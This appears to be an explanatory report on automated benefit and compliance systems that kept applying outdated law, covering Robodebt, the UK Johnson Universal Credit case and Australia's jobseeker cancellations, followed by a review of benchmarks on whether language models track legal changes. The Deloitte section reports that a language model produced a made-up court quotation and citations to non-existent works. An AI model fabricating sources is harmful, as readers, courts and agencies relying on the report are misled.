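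An appeal would also have made the cases public, whereas first-tier decisions on benefits were not. The inquiry found that, without appeals, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, was "shielded from the adverse publicity". People disputing a debt also could not easily find out that the tribunal had already rejected the method in other cases.

Some apparent defiance of rulings may have been ignorance of them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the senior official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted never having read an important 2017 tribunal decision, which found that robodebts were not legally enforceable. If that official had not read it, the people who maintained the program probably had not either.

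### The Amato case

The practice ended because of a test case in the Federal Court. According to the program, Deanna Amato owed A$2,754. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), written by her lawyers, says that the agency sent its letters to her old address, added a penalty when she did not reply, and then seized her tax refund. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the government conceded in a letter to the court the week before the hearing. On 27 November 2019 the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the key wording, which called the conclusion that Amato owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

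Orders made by agreement carry little weight as precedent because no judge has decided between two arguments. The government could have repaid Amato and continued to base debts on averaging alone, as it had done after losing in the tribunal, but that month it announced that it would stop. The government had now publicly admitted in a federal court that the method was unlawful, which made the method very hard to keep using on other people.

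By then the scheme had run for more than four years. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. In 2021 the court approved a class action settlement and declared debts invalid where the agency had relied only on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person earned a steady income. An agency with such evidence could still use an average.

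Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. Two years later, the inquiry, a royal commission, found that the department had felt free to reject the tribunal's reasoning. This shows that the department chose to continue the scheme, though not everyone involved necessarily understood the law.

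The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the agencies identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to the attention of senior officials, and that lawyers who advise on these decisions learn about the obligation to pay "due regard" to them. It also recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish important first-tier decisions on benefits. The Australian Government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle. They deal well with rulings that nobody passes on, and they make it harder to quietly ignore the others. But the report did not recommend making tribunal decisions binding on later cases. An agency can still give a decision due regard and reject it, and the recommendations don't say how many times it may lose before it has to appeal or change the program.

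### Universal Credit and the cost of changing a program

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people with low incomes, including many who work. A computer program calculates each person's payment once a month, for an assessment period that starts on the same day of the month as the person's first claim. The program adds up the wages reported during that period. If the claimant has children or a limited capability for work, it subtracts a fixed sum called the work allowance. It then reduces the benefit by 63% of the remaining wages.

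*Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a Court of Appeal case, concerned people whose payday fell at the end of this period. Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods began on the last day of a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day. When a month ended at a weekend, her wages arrived a day or two early and fell into the previous period. The program then counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

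The difference does not even out, because a claimant loses the work allowance in a month without wages. Johnson earned £472 a month and her maximum benefit was about £950, while the allowance was £192 in 2018.

| Wages counted in the period | Reduction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One month's, £472 | 63% × (472 − 192) = £176.40 | £773.60 |
| Two months', £944 | 63% × (944 − 192) = £473.76 | £476.24 |
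| None | £0 | £950.00 |

She receives £1,547.20 in benefit over two ordinary months, but £1,426.24 over a double month and an empty one, a loss of £120.96, or 63% of the allowance. A claimant with Johnson's dates lost the allowance four times in 2018, which reduced her benefit by about £484. This fits Johnson's own estimate of £500 a year. The swings were also hard to live with. Claire Woods, another claimant, received £64 in one month and more than £1,000 in several others. She turned down a promotion because a double month at the higher salary would have left her with no benefit.

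Johnson, Woods and two other working mothers began proceedings in 2018, and the High Court ruled for them on 11 January 2019. The judges found nothing in the department's papers to show that anyone had pointed out the problem to ministers when they designed the system. The regulation says the calculation is "to be based on" the amounts received in the period, and the judges thought this left room to adjust for a payment that belonged to another month. On that view, the program had encoded the regulation wrongly.

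The Department for Work and Pensions appealed, and on 22 June 2020 it lost on different grounds. Lady Justice Rose accepted the department's reading that the regulation did not allow adjustments. If it did, an official might have to decide which month to assign a builder's lump sum or a salesperson's bonus for work done months earlier. The regulations were written so that a computer could do the calculation, and she thought a court could consider that purpose when interpreting them. But she found it irrational not to have made an exception for people in Johnson's position, which in English law means that no reasonable minister could have made that choice. Claimants rarely manage to prove this. The other two judges agreed with her.

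The High Court thus held that the program misapplied the regulations, while the Court of Appeal held that it applied them correctly but that they lacked a necessary exception. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, attributes the double counting to the design of the computer system, which fairly describes what happened to the women. The courts' disagreement matters for the repair, however, because on the Court of Appeal's view the department had to change the regulations before a programmer could correct the calculation without departing from them.

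### How the court answered the argument from cost

The department had no policy reason for treating these women worse than other claimants, and its barrister conceded that the result was arbitrary. The department argued that any system for millions of people needs firm rules that produce some hard cases, and that an exception would be too expensive. Automation saved money and let payments adjust within days when someone's circumstances changed. By September 2018 the software had cost £1.3 billion, and the department expected to spend another £1 billion. One official said that enabling the program to move assessment periods would require a complete rebuild, costing many hundreds of millions of pounds at least. Another put the minimum cost of a new calculator at about £7.35 million, not counting the savings lost through delay.

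The alternative was for an official to correct each case by hand, which would take an hour and a half and might have to be repeated when the claimant changed jobs. The court had heard that the problem might affect 85,000 people. Correcting each case once would take 127,500 hours, about a year's work for 75 people, so the department had some reason to worry about the cost.

Lady Justice Rose did not believe that the only options were to rebuild the program or return to manual calculation. Anyone can work out years ahead which months will end on a weekend or a bank holiday. The program had the end date of each claimant's period, so it could look for two roughly equal payments in one period and move the second into the next. That would catch most cases, though perhaps not all. Officials designing the system in 2012 had told a minister that they were working on ways to flag unusual changes in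 earnings. The department had also amended the regulations many times since then "without fatally upsetting the computer".

She did not think a narrow exception would force the department to make others for people with irregular incomes. Lord Justice Underhill added that the exception would support the principle of counting monthly receipts, since the wages had fallen in the wrong month only because of the banks' calendar. In its guidance, the tax authority already told employers to report the normal payday when they paid early because of a weekend.

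The judges reached this view largely by inference, without independent technical evidence that the change would be cheap. The inference was reasonable because the department's two estimates covered different kinds of work and were far apart, and neither official had estimated the cost of the kind of narrow adjustment the judges had in mind. Lord Justice Underhill said that the case depended on its particular circumstances and did not affect the lawfulness of Universal Credit in general. If the harm were smaller, less predictable or harder to isolate, an agency could still defend a rule by citing the cost of changing its software.

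The government decided not to appeal. In a statement of 25 June 2020, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2020), a minister said that the affected claimants were hard to identify and that the department knew of only about 1,000 who had disputed their earnings. That is just over 1% of the 85,000 who may have been affected. Most of the others had probably not complained or did not know they could, so an agency that waits for complaints will find only a small share of the people affected by such a problem.

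New regulations went before Parliament on 20 October 2020, four months after the Court of Appeal's ruling and 21 months after the High Court's. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, they let the department move a reported wage payment into a different assessment period, which is close to what Lady Justice Rose had suggested. The department is unlikely to have completely rebuilt the software that quickly, though the speed does not show what the change cost.

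The *Johnson* ruling did not automatically correct earlier decisions, or even all later ones. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (Upper Tribunal, 2023), the department had awarded a claimant £0 for four assessment periods because two months' wages had fallen into each. It made two of those decisions before the ruling and two after it, in August and November 2020. A lower tribunal upheld all four in August 2021, more than a year after the ruling. The Upper Tribunal set them aside as unlawful and told the department to decide again.

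### Telling the causes apart

A wrong release date, debt or payment looks the same to the person affected, whatever caused it. To find the cause, someone can start with the agency's list of requested software changes. If nobody passed the ruling on, the list has no entry for it. If a programmer coded the ruling wrongly, the entry is marked as finished, as it presumably was in Washington for the ten years before a victim's family complained. If managers have put off the repair, the entry is still open and its date has been changed repeatedly, although in Washington two false records of completion could have misled anyone who checked only the status.

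An agency that has decided not to follow a ruling may have no entry for it either. Its reasons are more likely to be in legal advice or in decisions about whether to appeal. An auditor who examined only the software could not tell whether the agency had decided not to follow the ruling or nobody had passed it on, and might recommend better communication to an agency that already knew about it. With Robodebt, an auditor could have raised that question well before Amato's case reached the Federal Court by counting how often the agency lost at the tribunal over the same rule and how often it then appealed.

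## Why did Australia's jobseeker system keep applying a rule that Parliament had changed?

In April 2022 the Australian Parliament made a compulsory penalty for jobseekers optional, but the software that handled their cases kept imposing it automatically for more than two years. Because the change was made by statute rather than by a court ruling, nobody had to find a judgment and work out how far it applied. The new wording was public, and the department that ran the scheme had asked for it.

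The causes are unusually well documented because *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, draws on emails and written explanations from the two agencies responsible. The Ombudsman handles complaints about Australia's federal agencies and can also investigate them on his own initiative.

### Eight failures

The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018. It applies to people on unemployment benefits and a few related payments, who must meet "mutual obligations" such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy and runs the computer system. Contracted employment service providers supervise most of the jobseekers, and Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decides on the heaviest penalties.

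A jobseeker who misses an obligation without a valid reason receives a demerit. After the third demerit, the provider checks whether the person can meet the requirements, and after the fifth, Services Australia checks again. If both find that the person can, the person loses one week's payment for the next failure and two weeks' payment for the one after that. After one more failure, the person loses the benefit, has to apply again and receives nothing for four weeks. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*, cancellation usually comes at the eighth failure.

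### From "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 governs this last penalty. It gives the decision to the Secretary, the head of DEWR, in whose name officials at Services Australia act. In simplified form, the amendment changed one word:

```
Until April 2022:
the Secretary must cancel the payment
if the person has persistently failed to meet obligations
and has no reasonable excuse

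From 8 April 2022:
the Secretary may cancel the payment
if the same two conditions hold
```

The new word gave officials discretion. In a memorandum to Parliament, the government gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. That person may have no excuse for missing the appointment, but an official could now decide that they should not lose a month's income for it.

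The officials' procedure stayed as it had been since 2018:

1. Someone reports that a jobseeker who has already lost payments twice has missed another obligation.
2. An official at Services Australia considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse.
3. If the official accepts an excuse, they record that, and the payment continues.
4. If the official does not, they record the failure, and the software immediately cancels the payment.

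After April 2022 the law also required officials to decide, before the cancellation, whether it was appropriate for the particular person. The software had no place for that decision, and the Ombudsman found that officials did not consider the question on their own initiative either. The Dutch benefit officials also skipped a step that their program left out, but they could have edited the draft letter. An Australian official who thought the penalty too harsh could apparently prevent it only by accepting an excuse they did not believe or by not recording the failure.

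| What an official would conclude | Law until April 2022 | Law from April 2022 | Software throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person has a reasonable excuse | Payment continues | Payment continues | Payment continues |
| No excuse, and cancellation is appropriate | Must cancel | May cancel | Cancels |
| No excuse, but cancellation is not appropriate | Must cancel | Need not cancel | Cancels |

The outdated rule gives a wrong result only in the last row, so the error was hard to notice. Anyone who checked a sample of cancellations would have seen people without an excuse losing their payments, which the new law also allows. But the cancellations in the second row were also legally defective, because nobody had made the choice that the law required.

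Automation was not unlawful in itself, because the Act lets DEWR's Secretary use computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. Australian courts have not clearly settled whether a program can exercise a discretion, but that hardly matters here because neither a program nor a person exercised the discretion at issue.

DEWR counts 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, when it paused them. After that pause, another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a different provision, section 42AM, which covers people whose payment is already suspended and who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. DEWR paused cancellations under that section too, on 24 September 2024. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), from a review DEWR commissioned,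 lists 45 cancellations for October to December 2024. If these are the same 45, the software was still cancelling payments after both pauses.

### Two teams, each relying on the other

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had not planned or made any changes to its processes, because the amendment was supposed to reflect what officials already did. Services Australia sometimes cancelled a payment, accepted an excuse shortly afterwards and restored the payment at once, and the amendment was partly meant to give this practice a firmer legal basis.

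However, Parliament enacted a much broader power than that practice needed. In its memorandum, the government said that processes would stay the same, but also that officials could withhold a penalty that would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response". A programmer who read only the assurance, and not the new section, would have left the software alone instead of asking where an official was supposed to enter the decision.

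DEWR had staff who understood the software and staff who understood the law, but nobody there considered how the amendment would affect the automatic cancellations. The policy team wrote the instructions for the amendment and assumed that the legal team knew how the cancellations worked, including the automation. The legal team assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would do. The legal team later told the Ombudsman that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

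The Ombudsman's criticism of both teams is fair. A lawyer who changes "must" to "may" in a rule that officials apply to individuals should ask how they apply it, even if nobody has mentioned software. But a conscientious person could have made either mistake, because each team was relying on colleagues for the subject those colleagues knew best. Neither team was responsible for comparing the new section with the software.

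### Services Australia's question

In April 2021 DEWR emailed Services Australia a draft of the bill. It explained that replacing "must" with "may" would give more flexibility, and that it did not want to change how its processes operated. Services Australia replied that it needed more detail about the removal of "must" to confirm the effect, and that it was "critically important" for the agencies to discuss this and its other questions.

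They met on 27 April. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. DEWR added that the agencies could look at the matter again if any effects came up later. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pursued the question, and the agency could not produce any record of how it had concluded that nothing needed to change.

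Services Australia had asked what the new wording would do, but DEWR replied with what it intended the wording to do. The difference is decisive for a program because officials have to follow the section that Parliament passed, even if the department intended something else. DEWR's offer to reconsider was reasonable, but it depended on someone noticing a problem after both agencies had agreed there wasn't one.

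The Ombudsman attributes part of this to haste, because the amendment was a small piece of a large bill that the government introduced only a month after the meeting. Haste explains a poor conversation at the April 2021 meeting but not what happened over the following year, since the amendment took effect more than ten months after the bill reached Parliament. Staff could have used that time to compare the final text with the software.

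### Tests that could not find the fault

Before each release, DEWR tested whether the software's code and workflows matched the business rules, the department's written description of what the system should do. For section 42AF(2), those rules still required cancellation whenever there was no excuse. The software followed them, so it would have passed the tests.

Such tests do have a use. Between 2020 and 2024 DEWR discovered five other errors in the same system, mostly places where it departed from the department's own design. Two of them kept people in the penalty stage for too long and affected 1,165 jobseekers. Another let people enter that stage before Services Australia had finished checking whether they were able to meet their obligations. DEWR's staff found several of these errors through routine checks and analysis, but slowly. The last one had existed since 2018 and was found only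 in May 2024. The staff's checks did not find the outdated rule, which external lawyers noticed in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else.

Services Australia's quality checks covered whether the law supported a decision, but the people who designed and carried them out believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so they had no reason to mark a cancellation as wrong. A separate team investigated cases in which a customer had come to serious harm. The Ombudsman thought this team was also unlikely to have caught the problem, because its criteria required signs of poor administration and the cancellations appeared to have been properly administered.

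In its guidance on automated decisions, the Ombudsman's office advises agencies to start testing from the legislation. For this amendment, a tester could have used the case of the person who missed the morning appointment and came in the afternoon, with "payment continues" as the correct result. That test would have exposed the fault, because the tester would have found no way to enter an official's decision not to cancel.

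The error probably also went unnoticed because cancellations were rare. There were 985, or about 36 a month, in a scheme with about 640,000 participants. Most of those affected had little money and a long record of missed obligations, and had no obvious way to know that an official should have made another decision. Anyone who appealed would naturally have argued about their excuse for missing an obligation.

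Parliament had tried to guard against such problems. The Act that introduced the discretion also required DEWR's head to issue a Digital Protections Framework, binding safeguards for jobseekers who deal with automated systems. DEWR drafted one in 2022 and 2023 but postponed it after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would fit a planned reform of automated decisions across the government. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later, and he thought better-developed safeguards could have reduced the risk of the error. DEWR's draft seems unlikely to have done so, because the department described it as writing existing protections into law, and those protections had missed the fault.

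### Ten months of advice

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May 2021 | The government introduces the bill |
| 8 April 2022 | The new section takes effect |
| September 2023 | External lawyers warn DEWR that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations without announcing it |
| September 2024 | The lawyers complete their advice |
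| 4 December 2024 | DEWR's head informs the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | DEWR's head tells a Senate committee that 964 people may have been affected |

After the first warning, DEWR took almost six weeks just to formally request advice. The Ombudsman did not decide whether DEWR should have stopped cancelling payments in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. He thought that by March 2024 it knew enough to stop, and that from then on it was making jobseekers bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

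Both judgments seem right, and the first could be stronger. If cancellations came at an even rate, more than 300 of the 985 followed the initial warning, and more than 100 followed the draft advice. Pausing cancellations wrongly would have let a few dozen people a month keep a modest benefit a little longer, while each wrongful cancellation took four weeks' income from someone who was probably already below the poverty line. With so few cases, an official could also have considered each one by hand before anyone recorded the failure, so DEWR would not have needed to wait for the lawyers or the programmers.

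Arizona's prison staff applied a 2019 law by hand because their department's software could not. The law let some people convicted of drug offences earn earlier release by completing a programme in prison, but the software could neither identify who qualified nor calculate their new release dates. In 2021, employees told the Phoenix radio station KJZZ that hundreds of people were being kept in prison too long. Staff in Arizona knew about the fault, whereas nobody in Australia did for the first 17 months. But manual processing helps only the people whose files staff get to. Arizona's new rule also consisted largely of eligibility conditions and arithmetic, which programmers can encode once they have the time. The Australian amendment required a person's judgment, so correcting the code could only be part of the repair.

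### The agencies' replies and Deloitte's review

DEWR accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. DEWR also conceded that its decisions and computer system had not properly reflected the law under either the original 2018 framework or the 2022 changes. It described its oversight as fragmented across legal, policy and operational staff.

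Some of the recommendations address the causes more directly than others. The Ombudsman recommended that the agencies give everyone who works on new legislation a short guide showing who must check its effect on automated systems. In 2021, such a guide would have made someone responsible for that check, which each of DEWR's two teams left to the other. Annual training on discretion, which was also recommended, would have done less by itself, because even well-trained officials would have had nowhere to record a decision not to cancel.

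The system had faults beyond section 42AF(2). Deloitte finished reviewing the whole system in June 2025. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the system had become increasingly unstable, its logic did not match the intent of policy and legislation, and Deloitte could not vouch for its decisions. By July 2025 DEWR had paused five kinds of decision. One kind concerned people who lose a job through their own actions. DEWR has identified 8,546 people in this group whose penalties since 8 April 2022 may not have been valid, almost nine times as many as in the better-known group. The amended Act took effect on 8 April 2022, which suggests that the same Act caused both problems.

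The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for the review because the first published version contained apparent AI-generated errors, including a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to works that do not exist. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed the errors. One of the non-existent works, cited in a footnote to Deloitte's statement of 18 June 2025, is a book about Australia's benefits service attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a language model, and DEWR said that the recommendations had not changed.

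The case about section 42AF(2) rests on the two versions of the statute and on what the agencies told the Ombudsman, so the errors do not weaken it. Deloitte based its broader verdict on the software on interviews and a technical examination. The false footnotes do not refute that verdict, but they are a reason to seek other confirmation. Deloitte also stated that it was not giving legal advice and had generally not verified the information DEWR supplied. DEWR commissioned a separate legal review of whether its decisions complied with the law.

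### Who lost money, and who got it back

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examined what happened to the 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with 16% of those using the employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. An official might have weighed circumstances like these if the procedure had included the new decision.

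DEWR reviewed every cancellation and by 1 December 2025 had recommended compensation in 651 cases. It had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. Anyone it turned down could send more information, and anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, could make a separate claim.

DEWR reasoned that compensation is for actual loss, and that a person whose payment an official would have cancelled anyway had lost nothing through the error. This makes sense in principle, but it requires someone to work out, up to three years later, what an official would have decided about circumstances that nobody had a reason to record under the original procedure. The Ombudsman found it unfair to make jobseekers find old evidence of those circumstances, because the agencies had made the mistake and then waited so long to admit it. He thought DEWR should have helped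 people to describe all their losses before it decided how much to pay. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepts the recommendations addressed to the department.

Old information also stayed in circulation after the penalty was paused. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still sending letters warning jobseekers that their next failure could end their payment. Jobseekers who read these letters had no way to tell that the penalty was paused. DEWR did not publish updated guidelines for employment service providers until June. When a program is corrected, the letters and manuals that describe it evidently have to be corrected separately.

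### What has resumed

Cancellations under section 42AF(2) remained on hold in late 2026. Simon Duggan, who now heads DEWR, expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027 (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, 2026). He writes that the government has committed to involving people in key parts of the process and to making sure they exercise discretion where the law requires it. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports A$44 million in funding for repairs, much of it for human decision-makers. DEWR and Services Australia have also agreed a protocol that sets out who does what, and who consults whom, when they prepare new legislation.

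Two other parts of the framework came back on 26 October 2026. DEWR again suspends the payments of people who refuse suitable work, and cancels the payments of people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. The cancellation rule is the section 42AM penalty under which the 45 people lost their payments, and it affects far more people than section 42AF(2) did. According to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the returning rules in a single year before the pause.

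The Antipoverty Centre and four other groups on DEWR's advisory panel opposed the restart. They object that DEWR has not adequately shown how its new processes prevent unlawful decisions, and that people already wait more than three hours on its helpline to dispute a penalty. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports DEWR's statement that it is putting the necessary IT changes and better guidance and training in place. Duggan had made the restart conditional on successful testing. Outsiders could judge better if DEWR published the test cases along with the sections of the Act they came from.

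The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft when the cancellations resumed. DEWR had consulted the public on it in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament ordered it, and was still considering the responses.

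## Do language models keep up with changes in the law?

The outdated rule in the Australian jobseeker system was in one identifiable place, the step that cancelled a payment, and DEWR could switch that step off. A language model has no single step like this to switch off. It produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow, and its information about the law comes from the huge collection of documents its developers train it on. These include statutes, judgments, textbooks and forum posts from many different years, and many describe rules that no longer apply. Training turns these documents into billions of numbers, and nobody can identify which numbers hold a particular rule.

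When a legislature amends a rule, nobody can find the old version in the model and replace it. The developer can train a new model on more recent documents, but the older ones usually stay in the collection and may outnumber the new ones for years. The collection then mixes old and new law, without the start and end dates that a careful programmer attaches to each version of a rule.

Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, asked models to recite sections of three Chinese statutes as they stood in particular years, using 13 versions from 2000 to 2025. All the models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on older and newer ones. Retraining would presumably shift the best results to later versions, so a new model may recall this year's law better without recalling the law of ten years ago any better.

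### Two opposite errors

A model can apply a rule that the legislature has replaced, or apply the new rule to events that the old one still governs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses questions about German statutes to test for both errors.

In one question, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to a landlord's notice to leave. Before 1 January 2025 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough. A model that applies the older law will wrongly treat the objection as invalid. In another question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. German police have been allowed to do this only since August 2017, so the order was unlawful, but a model that applies current law will answer that it was lawful.

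A language model drafted 697 such questions from pairs of statute versions, and three legal reviewers kept 312 of them. Of these, 115 concern amendments that took effect after the tested models' training data ended in 2024. Answering the other 197 requires an older version of at least one section.

ChatGPT-5.1, answering from memory, reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions about recent amendments, but none of its 115 answers had fully correct reasoning. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can reach the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, so a member of the public, who may well trust a model's advice as much as a lawyer's, would have had no warning that an answer might be wrong.

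Claude Sonnet 3.7 did worse, at 24%, but declined to answer 22 of the questions. The models' instructions were to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient. Since this setting provided no texts, declining was arguably correct, and the models would mislead someone somewhat less often than their low scores from memory suggest.

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied the same weakness in five programs that predict the outcome of court cases, ranging from older neural networks to large language models. It defined 31 kinds of statutory revision, such as widening an offence, removing a condition or changing a sentence, and compared each program's predictions before and after the revision. The programs were reliable when the revision should have made no difference but performed poorly when it should have changed the outcome. A program that ignored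 revisions would show the same pattern. The language models adapted better when only the length of a sentence changed, and all the programs did better when the new wording stated the change than when it only implied it.

### New law applied to old facts

China's Civil Code replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage and other subjects on 1 January 2021. Courts still apply the old statutes to many earlier events, so a judge in 2023 may have to decide a dispute about a 2016 guarantee under the repealed statutes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, used this transition to build TALD-Bench, a collection of 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Courts applied the old statutes in half of these judgments and the Code in the other half.

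The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, then named the provisions that applied. Huang and colleagues scored each answer against the provisions that the court had cited:

```
score = provisions that the model names in the right version
        / all provisions that the court or the model names
```

If the court relied on two sections of the old Contract Law, and the model cites one of them correctly but cites the Civil Code version of the other, the score is 1/2. If the model also cited an irrelevant third provision, the score would fall to 1/3.

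The team tested nine models on repeated samples of 100 cases of each kind. Every model scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from applying the Code to a case that the old law governed. The table gives the results for four of the models at their highest reasoning settings.

| Model | New law applies | Old law applies | Old law applies, with a reminder |
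|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The reminder told the model to consider when the events happened and whether the law was retroactive, but it did not explain how to choose between the versions. The large improvement from such a small prompt suggests that the models had the necessary information but did not use it. In separate quizzes, all nine models could usually tell which statute a provision came from (at least 88% correct) and which law applied to a simply described situation (over 80%). Huang and colleagues tried the reminder only on cases governed by the old law. It might also lead models to apply old law to new facts, so users should test it on cases governed by the new law as well as the old.

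This error and the German tenant's problem probably have the same cause, though they look like opposites. Unless something draws attention to the date, a model tends to apply the law that was current shortly before its training ended. In 2026 that law included the five-year-old Chinese Civil Code, but for the older models in the German study it did not include amendments from 2025.

The Korean evidence mostly concerns changes made by courts. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) includes 100 questions about dates, of which 48 involve a change of precedent, 44 a ruling that a statute was unconstitutional and only eight an amendment. Each question summarises a real judgment, describes a change in the law and offers four combinations of dates for the act and the trial. The model must choose the combination for which a court would reach the same result, so random guessing would be right 25%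 of the time.

| Model and reasoning setting | Old rule governs | New rule governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-5, high | 49% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62% |

Models favoured new law on the Korean questions too, even though the questions describe the change. More reasoning reduced this preference considerably, which did not reliably happen in the Chinese study, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored under 0.03 at every setting. Reasoning probably helps only after the model has recognised that dates matter, which was obvious from the Korean questions but not from the Chinese case files. Consistent with this, models that did well on general reasoning tests were hardly better than others at choosing the right Chinese law until they got the reminder.

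Jung and colleagues also asked the models what had caused a change in the courts' decisions. With some reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified about 90% of the changes to a statute's text or validity but only 45% of the reversals of precedent. GPT-5 identified 71% and 54%, respectively. Each category had fewer than 30 questions, so the exact figures mean little.

### Giving the model the right text

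Developers can make a model rely less on memory by using retrieval. A program searches a collection of legal texts for passages that resemble the question, and the model uses those passages to write its answer. When a statute changes, someone can add the new text to the collection without retraining the model.

Ordinary retrieval doesn't solve the problem of dates, because two versions of a section usually match the question about equally well. An amendment may change only a few words. Thailand's Bankruptcy Act once protected certain buyers from "the two preceding sections", and a 1999 amendment replaced those words with a reference to section 115 alone. Buyers affected by section 114 lost their protection, but the two versions would score almost the same in a similarity search.

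A better method is to filter the collection by date before searching it. Each version of a section carries the dates between which it was in force, and the program extracts the date of the events from the question:

```
keep a version of a section only if
it came into force on or before the date of the events
and no later version had come into force by that date
```

The same filter addresses both errors. For the tenant's email, it supplies the 2025 rule, which was not in the model's training data. For the blood sample, it removes the current rule, which the model would otherwise tend to apply.

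Prior and colleagues tested the filter with two ways of finding the relevant sections, by similarity and from the statute's table of contents. They compared both with having the model answer from memory and with ordinary web search. The figures below show how often the model reached the right conclusion, excluding questions that needed several sections.

| Model | Law needed | Memory | Web search | Filtered, by similarity | Filtered, by contents |
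|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than its training | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than its training | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | An older version | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An older version | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | An older version | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |

Using similarity or the table of contents made little difference, but removing the date filter on a subset of the questions substantially reduced performance. The gains look larger for new law than for old, but Prior and colleagues tested different models on the two kinds of question, so their study cannot show which error is easier to prevent. Even with filtered texts, only about half of the answers on recent amendments had completely correct reasoning. Another model graded the answers, though its grades agreed closely with a legal expert's on a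 sample of 192.

Web search helped less, particularly with old law. Models using it scored 20 to 24 points out of 100 higher when the events happened after October 2014 than when they happened earlier. Search engines tend to favour recent pages, which mostly describe current law. The search terms also contribute to the gap, since models with search tools rarely put a date in their queries, as Fan and colleagues found. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train a small model on questions from different periods of Chinese law. It learned to search by date and was better than the other systems tested, including some much larger models, at applying the law of the right period.

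The largest study of how much models' answers worsen when they are given the wrong version of a law comes from Thailand. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked 156,650 court decisions and found that about half cite a provision that has since changed. They then gave 13 freely downloadable models 1,670 questions from real cases, with the sections the court had cited, either as they stood when the court decided or as they stand now. Other models graded the answers from 0 to 10 under the rules of the Thai bar examination.

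Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 points if the legislature had amended the section and by 0.79 if it had repealed it. The loss was 0.45 points where the amendment changed the rule that decided the case, and zero where it changed only the wording. When the models had to search for the law themselves, a date filter recovered only 0.11 points for amended law and 0.47 for repealed law, partly because the search found the right sections just 48% of the time with the filter and 40% without it.

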